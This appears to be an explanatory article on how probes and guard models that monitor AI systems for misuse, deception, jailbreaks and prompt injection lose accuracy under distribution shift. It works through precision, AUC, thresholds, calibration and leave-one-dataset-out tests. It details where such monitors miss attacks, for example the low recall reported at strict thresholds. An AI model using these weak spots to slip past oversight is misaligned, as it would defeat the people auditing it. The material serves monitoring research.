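# Distribution shift between benchmark and deployment data for probes and classifiers that audit AI systems

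## What probes and behavioural classifiers do, and how their data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a classifier and the data it is later used on. It matters for AI oversight because much of that work now relies on classifiers. Nobody can read every conversation people have with a widely used language model, so developers and outside auditors train small classifiers to flag the ones worth a closer look, such as attempts at misuse or replies in which the model deceives its user. The classifier computes a score for each item and flags those that score high enough. It is trained on labelled examples and usually tested on other examples from the same collection. The process that produced the collection is the benchmark distribution, and the process that produces the items the classifier scores in use is the deployment distribution. Many classifiers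 are almost perfectly accurate on benchmark data but much less accurate on deployment data.

### Two kinds of tool

A classifier that detects requests for help with a cyberattack should flag a user who asks how to carry out an SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database. It should not flag a user who asks how intruders got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, even though the two questions share much of their vocabulary. Both examples come from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who built classifiers of this sort for Google's language model.

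One way to build the classifier is to look inside the model that receives the request. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on them, and the simplest kind, the linear probe, needs one weight for each number in the vector. If xⱼ is the activation of token j at the chosen layer, w the list of weights and b a constant, the token's score is w·xⱼ + b: multiply each number by its weight, add up the products, add b. For a request of n tokens the probe takes the average:

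score = (1/n) Σⱼ (w·xⱼ + b)

The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled attack requests score high and the harmless ones score low, and it leaves the monitored model unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a request lies along it. Any property that distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones can influence that direction, even if it is unrelated to cyberattacks.

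The main attraction of probes is their low cost. The monitored model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a few multiplications. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the running cost.

A behavioural classifier judges a system only from its inputs and outputs. Many of these tools are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories. Its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that first word is the score. Google's later ShieldGemma, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026)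 describes it, takes one written policy and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with a threshold of 0.5. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a three-billion-parameter model that takes any safety question the operator writes in plain language and returns a single continuous score.

An operator can also skip the training and prompt a general language model with a description of what counts as a request for help with a cyberattack, add the user's request and ask for a verdict. Kramár and colleagues did this with several versions of Gemini. The method gives a decision directly, so there is no threshold to set. A probe's target is defined entirely by labelled examples, a guard model's by examples and a written policy, and a prompted model's by the operator's description and whatever the model learned in its general training.

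### Measuring performance

Suppose a cyberattack classifier has processed 1,000 requests, and experts have established which ones were attempts to get help with an attack. The counts here are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks help with an attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that raise one, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. Some studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.71 here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%. But a program that never raised an alarm would reach 90%, so accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when its target is uncommon.

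All these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 68,400 of them, only the attack request raised an alarm, so it must have scored higher. In 900, only the harmless request did, so the order must be wrong. Ranking the remaining pairs requires the scores themselves, so the counts alone show only that the AUC is between 0.76 and 0.99. The AUC can stay high even when the classifier becomes useless at its old threshold, for instance if every score rises by the same amount.

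### Three ways for data to shift

Write x for the classifier's input and y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and dataset shift, in the definition of Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, means that P(x, y) differs between training and use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

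P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). The first product describes which inputs occur and which label belongs to each. The second describes how common each class is and what its members look like. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the harmless texts in a benchmark might all be everyday chat, while the attack requests all contain program code. In deployment, thousands of programmers then paste in code for innocent reasons. A classifier that gave the right label for every possible text would be unaffected, but a real one is fitted only to the kinds of text in its examples, and this one may have learned to detect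 code instead of attacks.

Prevalence shift changes how common each class is while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Benchmark builders tend to collect positives and negatives in similar numbers. In the data of Inan and colleagues, for example, 6,769 of the 13,997 prompts (48%) were unsafe. Ordinary traffic is less balanced. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% unsafe. If attack requests went from half of the benchmark to a tiny fraction of real traffic and nothing else changed, precision would fall, but recall, false positive rate and AUC would stay the same because they don't depend on the balance between the classes.

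Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the correct label for the same input. For example, the people who labelled the benchmark may have marked every request that described an attack technique, while the company's policy covers only requests that would help someone carry one out. The question about Equifax would then be marked in the benchmark but fall outside the policy. Labelling rules written for one purpose may also lack a category needed for another. The original Llama Guard policy has six categories of harm, including weapons, drugs and "criminal planning" (whose examples include arson, kidnapping and theft), but none is specifically about cyberattacks.

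Majumdar and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard did not adapt well to a new definition of harm, although a guard model that takes a written policy can in principle follow a new definition as soon as the operator supplies it. On the random Bluesky posts, it reached an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. The definition of harm it learned in fine-tuning seems to have outweighed the one in its instructions. Concept shift is probably only part of the explanation, because social network posts with images also differ from the conversations on which Meta trained the first Llama Guard.

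Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought mixed shifts of this kind, where both factors change, were rarer than the pure types and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve at the time. Such shifts seem to be common in content moderation. Majumdar and colleagues also tested general models on posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled, 83.7% of which they judged unsafe. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.97 on these posts, compared with 0.42 and 0.67 on the random posts. Lower prevalence can explain the loss of precision but not the loss of recall, so the unsafe posts in the random sample must have been harder to recognise. The recall on the random posts is a rough estimate because it rests on only 27 unsafe posts, but the drop is large. One response to such cases is the notion of *factorizable joint shift*, which covers covariate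 and prevalence shift at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) develops this notion and cites the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only prevalence shift is not enough for common tasks.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reports that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. For example, if an operator sees the share of requests that raise an alarm double in a month, there may be twice as many attackers, or there may be a new group of harmless users who write in a way the classifier mistakes for an attack. Someone has to label a sample of the new requests to find out.

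A correction for one kind of shift may also fail under another. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, compared six methods for estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data. Many methods that earlier work had found robust to prevalence shift failed under other kinds, and none worked well under every kind they simulated. The literature is also inconsistent in its terms. Prevalence shift is also called label shift, target shift, prior shift and prior probability shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift that required P(y | x) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same.

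All of this concerns natural change in data, and a small gap under natural shift does not show how well the classifier would perform against an opponent who adapts to it.

### What is particular to probes

The input x is text for a guard model and the monitored model's activations for a probe, so a probe's data can shift even when the user's requests stay the same. A token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the same request produces different vectors when the developer puts different standing instructions in front of it. The activation also depends on the model's weights. If the developer retrains the model, a vector that used to accompany attack requests may come to accompany something else. For the probe this is concept shift, because the correct label for a given x has changed, even though the requests and the definition of an attack have not. In both cases, the input to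 a guard model that reads only the user's request would stay the same.

Rounding in the hardware can also shift a probe's inputs, because it varies with the numerical format and with how many requests the machine processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three open models by training 768 probes under one configuration and running them under others. When the probes took their input from the last token of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages, most of which may lie further from the threshold than a borderline security question does. Still, rounding looks like a minor concern for a classifier of incoming requests.

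### From measuring instrument to alarm

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition models to measure how easily it could extract an image's category at that stage. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine, which take readings without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Training and testing on one collection of images made sense for this purpose. A good result showed that a linear classifier could extract the category for those images, but not whether the same weights would work on other data.

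Research on shift in real applications developed largely separately from this work. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the data shifted for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital or a different camera. A tumour detector had an average accuracy of 93.2% on tissue slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. A classifier of toxic online comments, closely related to today's guard models, was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in its worst group, with comments grouped by the demographic identities they mentioned. These figures show how much accuracy can fall, but not how often such drops occur, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others, including product reviews from new categories and later years, where a real shift had caused no appreciable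 loss.

Koh and colleagues also warned that a classifier may do worse on new data because the new data are harder, in which case it would have done badly there even with the right training. Separating this from the effect of the shift requires holding the test data fixed and varying the training data. They did this for a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Its accuracy on the new fields was 49.6% after training on other regions alone and 63.3% when the training set included some images from the new regions, so the shift lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. In records of police stops in New York, they found large disparities between groups that did not shrink when they trained models specifically on the worst-served groups, and they attributed the disparities to noisier data.

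The two lines of work now overlap because developers use probes as alarms. Khatri lists probes for truthfulness, deception and high-stakes conversations, along with misuse monitors that already run in production. Kramár and colleagues report that simpler probe designs failed on inputs much longer than those in training, and that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini.

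## From a benchmark score to alarms in use

A classifier can rank deployment conversations as well as it ranked benchmark ones and still fail as an alarm. This happens when positives become so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct ones, or when the scores shift and nobody adjusts the threshold.

### Precision when positives are rare

Suppose a monitor scores N conversations and a share π of them, the prevalence, are positive. Write r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The monitor raises πrN correct alarms and (1 − π)fN false ones. The share of alarms that are correct does not depend on N:

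precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% screens a million conversations, 100 of them positive, it catches 90 of the positives and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged conversations to find one real case. If a higher threshold reduces the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 50%, the monitor raises 50 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 33%.

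| | False positive rate | Recall | Precision, half positive | F1, half positive | Precision, 1 in 10,000 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 1% | 90% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.9% |
| Strict threshold | 0.01% | 50% | 99.98% | 0.67 | 33% |

On a benchmark where half the examples are positive, both thresholds have high precision and the loose one has the higher F1. An operator with few reviewers would probably want the strict one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) rejects benchmark F1 as a guide to deployment because it depends on the benchmark's artificially high prevalence.

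The formula is simpler as a ratio of correct to false alarms, which is π/(1 − π) × r/f. Harmless conversations outnumber positive ones 9,999 to 1 here, so r/f has to reach 9,999 for half the alarms to be correct. It is 90 at the loose threshold and 5,000 at the strict one. Recall can rise only from 90% to 100%, while the false positive rate can fall a hundredfold, so most of the possible gain in precision comes from reducing false positives. False positives also limit precision in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers. If 2% of citations were faulty, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%. Two DeepSeek models that caught at least 89% of the faulty citations would fall below 3% because they wrongly flagged more of the sound ones.

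So precision measured on a benchmark does not apply to data with a different prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured an average precision of 0.955 for a detector on two pools of data in which 100% and 82% of items were positive. On a pool with 10.5% positives, precision was 0.183. The formula predicted 0.177 from that pool's prevalence and recall. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful actions, therefore reports precision at a stated deployment prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of prevalences, since operators rarely know the true one and need labelled traffic to estimate it. In its example, precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%. It also suggests running the check only at high-value decisions, which can raise the prevalence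 among the items checked.

The reasoning above assumes that r and f are constant, which is right only if each class looks the same in deployment as in the benchmark. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at 2% prevalence, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 0.117 when the negatives were only ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 when they were only difficult ones.

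The Bluesky results of Majumdar and colleagues contain a more extreme case. Solving the formula for Gemma 4's false positive rate gives roughly 74% on posts that moderators had already labelled and under 3% on random posts. If only the prevalence had changed, precision on the random posts would have been about 3% or 4%, not 42%. The harmless posts that moderators label evidently look far more like unsafe ones than the average post does.

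### AUC and the lowest false positive rates

The AUC does not depend on prevalence, because adding ten thousand times as many negatives of the same kind leaves the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged. That makes it convenient for comparing classifiers across benchmarks, but an operator cannot tell from it how many alarms will be false.

It also gives very little weight to the thresholds monitors use. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, f rises from 0 to 1 and recall rises with it. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve:

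AUC = ∫₀¹ r(f) df

The part of the curve below a false positive rate of 1% is 0.01 wide, and recall cannot exceed 1, so this part adds at most 0.01 to the AUC. A classifier with zero recall below a 1% false positive rate and perfect recall from there on would have an AUC of 0.99. The region below 0.01%, which contains the strict threshold, adds at most 0.0001, which most papers would round away.

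In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the discrepancy for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The detectors used the internal computations of four open chat models. A linear probe on Llama 2 had an average AUC of 0.95 across twelve kinds of jailbreak, but at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, it caught an average of 36% of jailbreaks. The best internal detector caught 42%.

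They recommend reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate. The tester scores a large sample of harmless traffic, sets the threshold so that only a chosen share α of the sample scores above it, and then measures what share of the positives exceed that threshold. Setting the threshold requires no positive examples, and the result does not depend on prevalence. The tester can choose α based on how much reviewers can read. For example, a team that can read 1,000 flagged conversations per million can use a rate of about 0.1%. Developers can also combine missed cases and false alarms into one weighted score, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini.

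Reporting recall at one false positive rate is still not enough, because recall can change steeply with that rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a guard model's recall at six false positive rates. The false positives come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| False positive rate on WildChat | Recall on 105 requests the monitored model had answered | Mean recall on 24 other harmful sets |
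|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The 105 requests are probably a hard test, since the monitored model had not refused them. But recall at a rate of 0.1% is close to zero on the other sets too, which readers could not infer from the recall of 62% at a rate of 5%.

Certifying a very low false positive rate also requires a lot of harmless data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how much is needed when the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The true false positive rate then exceeds α only if all m examples missed the top-scoring share α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping that probability below 5% requires m to be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α), which is 59 examples for a rate of 5%,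 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 harmless examples, too few to certify even a rate of 10%, so the monitor had no valid threshold. Tied scores also limit how low the rate can go. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if 2% of harmless items get the maximum score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least those 2%.

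Certifying a limit on false positives lowers recall. Gao's monitor for high-stakes conversations, which combined a probe with a text classifier, had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of positives at a threshold certified for 5% false positives. That threshold was the highest of the scores from 69 harmless examples, and it gave a false positive rate of 0.7% on the test data. The monitor therefore missed some positives because the certified threshold was stricter than the 5% limit required, not because it separated the classes poorly.

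A predictor with a lower AUC can be the better alarm, so AUC is not a reliable way to choose between them. When Gao trained a predictor of refusals to do well only at false positive rates below 10%, its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At the threshold certified for 10%, however, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method does not always help, since aiming it at 5% cut recall from 72% to 57%.

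### When the scores move and the threshold does not

Suppose harmless conversations have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. If positives have the same spread and a mean of 3.61, recall is 90% and the AUC is 0.995. Now suppose every score rises by 0.5, perhaps because the developer has added a standing instruction to the start of each conversation. The AUC is still 0.995, but the threshold is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so 3.4% of harmless conversations exceed it. In the million conversations, false alarms rise from 9,999 to about 33,900.

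A fall of 0.5 may be worse because it is harder to notice. False positives drop to 0.24%, which looks like an improvement, while recall drops from 90% to 78%.

Strict thresholds are more fragile because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further from its mean. The same rise of 0.5 multiplies a false positive rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.01% by 6.4. If only the harmless scores rise, the AUC falls, but only from 0.995 to 0.986. A tester who looked only at the AUC would be unlikely to suspect that false alarms had more than tripled.

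Tehabsim and colleagues found shifts of this size and larger. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. The linear probe's false positive rate, depending on the model, was 12% to 20% on the ToxicChat dataset and 15% to 26% on WildChat. With only 200 prompts, chance could push the rate to about 9%, which is too low to explain these results. A likely reason is that Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless examples used to train the probe, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false positives back to 5% or less, but the probe's average recall fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, because the higher recall had depended on far more false positives than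 the 5% target allowed.

Probes often lose less performance than this in a new domain, though a few cases are much worse. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built probes for violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains and tested each probe on all the other domains. Mean AUC fell only from 0.952 in the original domain to 0.943 in the others. A threshold set for 5% false positives gave a median of 7% in other domains, which many operators could accept, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. An operator with no labelled data from the new domain cannot know which of these rates to expect.

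Raising the threshold as a precaution does not always help. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a classifier based on text similarity had a threshold so high that it raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The high threshold had also cut detections for Luna from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

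Guard models often come with a default threshold of 0.5, which has the same weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including one of their own, in *Safety Reconstructed*. On ToxicChat, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked prompts best, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.905. But its F1 at the 0.5 threshold was only 0.69, lower than that of four models that ranked prompts less well. At the same threshold, it reached an F1 of 0.90 on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words.

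### Reading scores as probabilities

Operators may also want to treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the item is positive. A classifier is calibrated if this works: among all items with a score of p, a share p are positive. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items nₘ in its bin out of N in total:

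ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, regardless of how often they were right. Newer systems are also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. The probes of Sadhu and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains. *CorrectGuard* (2026) presents models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct. On 13 held-out datasets, they ranked verdicts well, but even the best-calibrated model had an average calibration error of 0.206.

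A common fix is temperature scaling, which moderates overconfident scores by dividing their log-odds by a positive constant fitted on labelled examples. This never moves a score across 0.5, so an operator who uses that threshold gets the same alarms as before. Contextual calibration uses an input without content to estimate the model's general leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe", then removes that leaning. It can change verdicts and needs no labelled data. Liu and colleagues found that it worked well for prompts, while temperature scaling was better for replies. *UniGuard* (2026) builds calibration into training instead, and reports that a confidence threshold tuned on development data stayed useful on unfamiliar kinds of input.

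Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated for one prevalence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when the same observations should lead to a different diagnosis. If the new prevalence is known, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that an item x is positive are

odds = π/(1 − π) × P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)

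Under pure prevalence shift, the second factor stays the same. To move from the benchmark prevalence π₀ to the deployment prevalence π₁, it is enough to replace the first:

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

On a benchmark where half the examples are positive, a score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If one conversation in 10,000 is positive in deployment, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The benchmark score would have to be 0.9999 for the corrected probability to reach 50%. The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so the ranking and the AUC do not change. For raising alarms, it has the same effect as moving the threshold.

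*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that correcting scores for a new base rate leaves any existing error in the log-odds the same size. Suppose the correction turns a benchmark score of 0.99 into a probability of 1% in use. If only 90% of the benchmark items with that score were really positive, the true odds were 9 to 1, not 99 to 1, and the corrected probability should be 0.09%. An error of nine percentage points on the benchmark therefore becomes an elevenfold overestimate in use.

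Correcting for prevalence alone fails when attacks or harmless conversations look different in deployment than in the benchmark, because the likelihood ratio changes too. Suppose program code appears in 50% of attack requests and 0.5% of harmless ones in the benchmark, a ratio of 100. If code still appears in 50% of attacks in deployment but in 5% of harmless conversations, the ratio is 10, and the correction overstates the odds that a conversation with code is an attack by a factor of ten.

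Choosing a new threshold may not fix a classifier that performs worse on new data. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on their original kind of data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the old thresholds, the probes raised false alarms on 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. New thresholds chosen on labelled matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped.

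## Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

Near-perfect scores usually come from a random split. The developer pools several datasets, shuffles the items, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, a common version, the developer divides the pool into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. No test item is in the training data, but almost every test item shares its source with many training items. If the pool includes 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, about 8,000 are in each training set and the rest are in the test set.

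In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results for probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and presented the paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference. However, the datasets are public, and Fomin released the code.

The collection has 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of which are malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the material a model processes. For most tests, Fomin merged a small password dataset into a larger one, which left 17 datasets. Six of these are entirely malicious, five entirely benign, and six mixed.

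When every example in a dataset has the same label, a classifier can label them all correctly just by recognising the dataset. For example, every Enron email is benign, and every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, is an attack. All the Mosscap prompts come with the same standing instruction, which contains the password. A probe that labelled any prompt with this instruction as an attack would be correct on all of Mosscap, whatever the user had written.

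The dataset sizes can be used to calculate how well a program could do from an item's source alone. If it guessed the more common label in each source, it would be right about 90% of the time. If it scored each item by the share of malicious items in its source, its AUC would be about 0.97.

### How the test works

The leave-one-dataset-out test removes this advantage. The tester removes one dataset, such as Enron, trains a probe on all the others and uses it to score the Enron emails. The tester then puts Enron back and repeats the process with the next dataset. After 17 rounds, every item has a score from a probe that had no training examples from its source. Researchers already used the method in other fields, and Fomin's contribution was to apply it to datasets of malicious prompts.

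Most of the probes were logistic regressions on the activation of the last token in the user's message, with a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy equals recall on an entirely malicious dataset, and one minus the false positive rate on an entirely benign one. An AUC can't be calculated without both classes, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from all the datasets and calculated a single AUC.

| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
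|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a random attack scored below a random benign prompt 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time with the dataset held out. The smallest Qwen model's AUC differed by 16.9 points between the two methods. Cross-validation also ranked the models misleadingly, with both Qwen models slightly ahead of Llama. Fomin chose the layer for each model by its held-out accuracy, so the held-out results are probably a little optimistic.

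Pooling makes the AUC harder to interpret because it compares scores from different probes. If the probe trained without Enron generally gives higher scores than the one trained without Mosscap, some pairs will be in the wrong order even if each probe ranks items well within any one dataset. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test at the same company with 29 datasets and five probe designs. The effect was clear for one design, which had an average AUC of 0.844 within the datasets that contained both classes but only 0.747 after pooling.

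Removing a dataset can also change the balance of classes in training. Without a large malicious dataset, attacks make up a smaller share of the training examples, which tends to lower the scores of the held-out attacks. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* by leaving out one item at a time from random data. The AUC of a logistic regression should have been 0.5 but averaged 0.23. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should offset much of this bias.

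Pooling probably does not explain most of the gap. When David and colleagues averaged the AUCs computed within individual datasets, which avoids pooling, the five designs still scored between 0.81 and 0.92, while a linear probe reached 0.998 in cross-validation.

### Which datasets cause trouble

Six of Fomin's datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without that dataset in the training data.

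| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

This is close to the check that Koh and colleagues recommended for separating shift from difficulty, although the two columns use different samples from each source. Deepset seems to be hard whether or not it is held out, and the gap of 2.5 points could be chance because its test set has only 116 items. On Enron, holding out the source raised the false positive rate from 0.8% to 17.4%, possibly because many of the emails left in the training data contained attacks.

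The largest gap is on Jayavibhav, where half the items are malicious, so recognising the source doesn't help the probe classify them. To reach 94.5%, the probe must have learned some difference between that dataset's attacks and its benign prompts, and much of what it learned did not apply to other datasets. Single-class datasets are therefore only part of the problem. Across five of the six mixed datasets, the average gap was 12.5 points. Fomin left out BIPIA because 95% of its items are attacks, and including it raised the average to 41.1 points.

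Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. At a threshold of 0.5, the Gemma probe classified only 68.3% of held-out items correctly, compared with 81.8% for the Llama probe, even though the Gemma probe had a slightly higher AUC. But the AUC on BIPIA was only 0.655, so a new threshold would not have made the probe reliable there.

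Results for one dataset also varied widely between models. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the replies of software tools, such as a product description containing an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. With InjecAgent held out, the probe detected 98.9% of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, it detected 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer.

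Even the 98.9% may not mean that the probe could recognise an injection. InjecAgent has no benign items, and none of the five benign datasets in the collection consists of tool use, so a probe that flagged every conversation with a tool would have done just as well. David and colleagues included benign tool use in their larger collection. Their linear probe caught all of InjecAgent when that dataset was held out, but it also flagged 93% of xLAM, a set of benign requests that involve tools, when that was held out. Another design flagged only 0.1% of xLAM but caught just 6.6% of InjecAgent.

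### Guard models and prompted judges

Fomin compared the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with two of Meta's guard models, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on the benign datasets matched the other tool's. The figures below are recall, and the probe's are for held-out datasets. The indirect injections come from BIPIA and LLMail, in which the attacks are inside emails, tables or code.

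| Tool | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
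| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The probe did much better than Llama Guard and the judge on indirect injections, but worse on harmful requests, which Llama Guard is designed to detect. Fomin writes in the summary that the probe also beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched false positive rate, but in the table Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many of the attacks in emails, tables and code. Neither guard model could process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent, so Fomin could not test them on that dataset. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Fomin retrained the probe with each test dataset held out but used the guard models as released, and their training data may have overlapped with the test data.

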